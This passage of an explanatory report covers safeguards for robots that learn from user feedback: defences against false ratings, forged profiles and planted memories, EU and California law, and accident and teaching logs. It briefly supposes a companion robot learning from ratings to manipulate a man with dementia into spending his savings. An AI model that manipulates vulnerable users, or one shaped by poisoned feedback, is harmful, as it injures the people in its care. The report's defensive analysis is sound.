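The general score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how violent, frightening or otherwise unsuitable a film is for someone with a given sensitivity. The trigger is 1 if the film contains the specific thing that person wants to avoid, and 0 if it doesn't. A trigger can raise the risk but can't lower it. For example, a film with a general score of 0.3 gets a risk of 1 if it includes a needle scene and the viewer is afraid of needles.

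With a rule like this, someone who forged a profile couldn't unlock anything dangerous, but they could still cause harm by adding restrictions. For example, an abusive person could record that their partner was suicidal, and the robot would then refuse to bring the partner their medication. A nurse with a legitimate question about a dangerous dose would get the same refusal as everyone else, unless the system had a reliable way to check professional roles. The rule works best when people state their own sensitivities and can see and correct what the system has recorded.

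### Which defences have worked on a robot

Few of these defences have been tested on physical robots, and the tests with Nao and Pepper didn't involve users trying to corrupt what the robots learned. The last column of the table refers to the studies discussed here.

| Defence | Failure it addresses | Main weakness or cost | Tested on a physical robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated roles | Strangers teaching the robot | An authorised person may be the abuser | No |
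| Teaching by an expert | Learning from users' approval | Takes time, and the expert can be wrong | Yes, Nao and Pepper, but not against misuse |
| Per-user limits | One account sending many ratings | Multiple accounts, repeated small pushes | No |
| Robust aggregation and learned trust | A hostile minority of raters | May ignore honest minorities | No, only simulated robot control for learned trust |
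| Quarantine for doubtful memories | Planted preferences | Delays some genuine changes | No, only simulated conversations |
| Bounded exploration | A wrong guess that never gets corrected | May waste time or cause distress | No |
| Expiry and reset | An outdated user model | Doesn't correct biased starting assumptions | No |
| Fairness audits and relearning | Unequal treatment of groups | Needs sensitive data, slow for small groups | No, only case studies |
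| Fixed physical limits | Learned behaviour that is physically dangerous | Can't judge words or intentions | Yes, on several kinds of robot |
| Separate ethical layer | Foreseeable harm to the user | Can be reversed by whoever controls the code | Yes, two Nao robots |
| Personalised guardrails | Dangers specific to one user | Wrong, biased or forged profiles | No, only text agents |

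## Safeguards in products, institutions and law

Some protections work the same way whatever algorithm a robot learns with. They include registers of robots, rules on what companies may sell, and investigations after someone gets hurt.

### What the experts ranked highest

The Dawes Centre panel that ranked robot crimes also proposed 17 countermeasures and judged their potential for implementation. According to *Anticipating Crime and Security Risks Enabled by Social Robots*, the three most promising were registration or identity markers, assessing risks in advance, and cybersecurity. The highest-ranked countermeasures would not necessarily prevent the most harm.

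If robots were registered like cars, staff who found one in a restricted corridor could trace its owner. A company could also accept ratings only from registered robots, which would make it harder for one person to open ten accounts. But if a hacker had taken over a robot, the register would identify its owner rather than the hacker. Registration would also do little about an abusive partner, because everyone in the home already knows who owns the robot.

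*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes BS 8611, a 2016 British standard that companies can use to assess risks in advance. It lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy. The older international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, deals with safety hazards such as unexpected movement, and doesn't cover toys or medical robots. An assessment before release could catch a design flaw like Tay's "repeat after me" function, but is less likely to catch something that one robot learns in its second year with a family.

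Cybersecurity can keep outsiders from hijacking a robot, stealing its user models or rewriting its ethical layer, but it does not stop the owner from misusing the robot.

### Europe's rules for machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. It includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", although the testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't give a technical definition of the term. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit Windsor Framework, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms.

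Manufacturers will have to assess hazards that could arise over a machine's whole life, including foreseeable hazards from the learning they have planned. They will also have to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a child testing what a robot will repeat. It is less clear whether a campaign of false ratings fits that description, though each published experiment on feedback poisoning makes such a campaign more foreseeable.

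The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. Two of them involve self-evolving behaviour, but only where the learning system performs a safety function. An outside body would have to assess a learned system that stops a robot's arm when someone comes near, but probably not one that decides how often to remind a patient about medication, although a mistake in the reminders could be just as dangerous.

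The Machinery Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so it is poorly suited to problems such as a tutoring robot that underestimates a child. But it does require self-evolving machines, where relevant, to explain what they are about to do and why, which could help a patient whose robot has shortened their exercises without telling them. Some home robots may fall outside the regulation because it excludes many household appliances and information technology products that other EU rules cover.

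### The AI Act's bans and delays

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

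These bans can apply to a robot that was harmless when sold, because they cover use as well as sale, and effects as well as the maker's aims. If a companion robot learned from ratings to encourage a man with dementia to spend his savings, the ban on exploiting vulnerability could apply even if nobody had planned this. The ban on manipulation is less certain to apply, because a court would have to decide whether a technique that emerged from ratings was "purposefully" manipulative. Selling the man one unwanted meal kit might not count as significant harm under either ban.

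The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept these bans and added two more, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. A company can break them without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The safeguards must include correcting misuse that the company observes or hears about, so the duty continues after release.

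The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to certain listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, including rules on monitoring products after sale. These monitoring rules should suit a learning robot better than a single test, but manufacturers don't have to follow them yet.

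If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can sell more of the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Care robots that have each learned something different would presumably still share one design, so learning alone probably wouldn't end this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

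One amendment could make fairness audits easier. In exceptional cases, companies may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The tutoring robot that never gave Robin hard tasks had this kind of feedback loop. Companies may do this only if other data wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They can't pass it to anyone else, which could make it harder to pool logs from robots run by different organisations. The wider permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

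### California's chatbot and toy laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by its abilities, which include meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. This definition would probably cover a companion robot that talks. Companies must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if users might reasonably think it is human, and must have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Both duties apply for as long as the company offers the chatbot, so they also cover one that gets worse through use. Individuals can sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

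On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, a stricter law to protect users under 18. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use a companion chatbot must switch off its memory of past conversations by default, and only a parent can switch it on. For users aged 16 or 17, memory may be on by default if the company has effective controls to stop memory from weakening the chatbot's safety measures. This condition addresses the kind of failure Guo and colleagues measured, in which harmless memories made agents more likely to comply with harmful requests. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

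The memory rule may not cover everything a robot learns. It restricts the reuse of past conversations but exempts information needed to "enable user preferences". A robot might therefore build a user model from a child's facial reactions while its conversational memory was off. Parents also control most of the settings, which assumes that they will act in the child's interests. The law relies on parents less in a crisis. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent, unless this risks serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

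*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the new law replaces the earlier law's specific protections for minors, including a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. As the text is written, the old protections appear to end on 1 January 2027 and their replacements start on 1 July, so companies would be free of those duties for six months.

The same day, Newsom signed a temporary ban on sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) confirms the age limit, which was 12 or under in an early draft by the California Legislature (2025). The ban should start on 1 January 2027 and ends on 1 January 2031. The enacted text gives no start date, but ToyNews' *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reported in November 2026 that sales would pause from 1 January. Non-urgent California laws also usually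 take effect on 1 January of the following year, and the California Legislature's analysis classes this one as non-urgent.

The age limit applies to the toy rather than the buyer, so a shop could still sell a family a companion robot designed for adults. A toy that had no memory of past conversations might also remain legal, because it couldn't sustain a relationship. Yet the BBC's test suggests that a toy can give a harmful reply just because it misheard a word.

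The pause covers making and selling toys, so it won't affect toys that children already have. It may not cover a toy that a company sells with a few fixed phrases and later turns into a companion chatbot through a software update. Adam's Law could apply to that toy, but most of the law's protections won't start until July.

### Why testing before sale isn't enough

Before selling a machine in the EU, a manufacturer must show that the machine meets the health and safety requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Testing one unit of an ordinary machine reveals a lot about the others because they all work the same way. But personalised robots may be identical when they leave the factory and behave differently after a year in different homes.

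A manufacturer could let a robot learn from many simulated households before selling it. If a dangerous behaviour would develop in a share *p* of households, the probability of missing it in *n* simulations is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 300 simulations and a *p* of 1%, this is about 5%. Passing all 300 simulations would therefore still be compatible with a problem in one household in 100, or 100 homes if the company sold 10,000 robots. The calculation also assumes that the simulated households resemble the real ones, and a hostile user would try something the manufacturer hadn't simulated.

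Another approach is to reassess the product after a large enough change. The Machinery Regulation counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk. The change must also make it necessary to add protective devices that alter the machine's safety controls, or to take extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Adam's Law uses the same term for a new version, release or other update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance. The table tests changes in a talking robot against both definitions. The answers are inferences from the legal texts, and neither definition applies yet.

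| Change after sale | Substantial modification in the EU? | Substantial modification in California? |
|---|---|---|
| The user model adjusts as the manufacturer planned | No | Probably not |
| The company releases a retrained shared model | No, if planned | Yes, if it materially changes the chatbot |
| An owner teaches the robot an unforeseen, dangerous movement | Only if it then needs new guards or strengthening | Probably not |
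| An intruder plants a false memory | Probably not | Probably not |

Under the EU definition, the more learning a manufacturer plans for, the fewer later changes count as modifications. But the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards of all the planned learning before the sale. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how carefully anyone checks the assessment.

Requiring an outside assessment of every change would be impractical. A company that retrained its model as often as Cursor does, up to once every five hours, would need about 1,750 assessments a year. Inspectors could instead focus on limits that learning can't change, such as the maximum force of a grip, while the company reran its own safety tests before each release. Inspectors could also test a sample of robots after months in real homes.

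California will require independent child-safety audits every two years, with the first due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including many makers of robots and toys, are exempt until 2032.

### Investigating an accident

Some problems will become apparent only after someone has been hurt. Winfield and colleagues want accidents involving social robots to be investigated as rigorously as air accidents. Investigators would aim to prevent further accidents, so they would work separately from anyone trying to assign blame. In aviation, this separation encourages staff to report mistakes openly.

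Investigators would need a record of what a robot did. Researchers have proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store samples of what the robot saw and heard, where it was, how it moved, what it said and the main decisions its software made. It would also record the state of its battery and internet connection.

An invented case illustrates the method. Rose, an older woman who lives alone, falls while reaching for a high cupboard. A neighbour finds her on the floor, while the robot that should have called for help is wandering around the flat. The robot's black box shows that it had been losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its sensors were producing bad data. A cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the housing complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged the sensors.

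The investigators then link causes to effects by asking whether each event would have happened without the one before it. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Rose had forgotten her emergency bracelet, but it wouldn't have helped because it also relied on the hub. The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose probably hadn't understood. The investigators recommend a backup connection and automatic alerts to an engineer.

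An invented case can't show that the method works in practice. The researchers planned to stage accidents with real robots and have volunteers investigate them. They also asked whom a family should call, since without an independent investigator the family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

### A record of who taught the robot

A black box has limited storage and overwrites its oldest data. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours, and the black box in Rose's robot kept the last 24. That is enough to show a lost connection, but not something the robot learned three months earlier. A robot that learns would also need a teaching log, which would record each piece of feedback that changed its behaviour, who gave it, how the robot identified them, and what changed.

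In an example with invented numbers, a care robot has stopped reminding a man to take his tablets. It gives reminders only while its estimate that they are welcome is at least 0.25. The estimate started at Beta(5, 5), or 0.5. Since then, the robot has interpreted the man's expression as annoyed eight times, and a relative has given the reminders six thumbs-down. Each of these counts as a failure:

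- **With all the feedback:** 5 / (10 + 14) = 0.21, so the reminders stop
- **Without the relative's ratings:** 5 / (10 + 8) = 0.28, so they continue
- **Without the man's expressions:** 5 / (10 + 6) = 0.31, so they continue

By the test used in Rose's case, both the relative and the man's expressions contributed to the failure. The final estimate of 0.21 alone wouldn't show this. Neither the estimate nor the log can establish whether the relative meant any harm.

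Tracing a learned behaviour to the feedback that caused it would be harder in a shared model. The company would have to keep the feedback used for each release, then retrain an earlier version without the suspect ratings to see whether the behaviour disappeared. If users had since deleted their data, the company might be unable to repeat the training accurately.

The log would be both valuable to investigators and intrusive because it would show who was at home, what they asked for and what annoyed them. Keeping only the robot's interpretation, such as "annoyed, 8:02", would reveal less than keeping the video. But investigators then couldn't check whether the robot had misread the man's face, which is a particular risk if he has dementia.

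An abusive account holder could misuse the log just as they could misuse the robot's memory, so the account password should not be enough to open or erase the log. The company could encrypt the log and give the key to an independent investigator, though the police might still get access with a warrant.

If the company keeps the log for longer, an investigator can trace slower changes, but the log also exposes more of people's private lives. Adam's Law sets a minimum of three years for keeping certain records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. A teaching log would cover far more of ordinary life, so a shorter period might be reasonable. Replacing names with codes would give some protection in a hospital with hundreds of patients, but very little in a home with two people.
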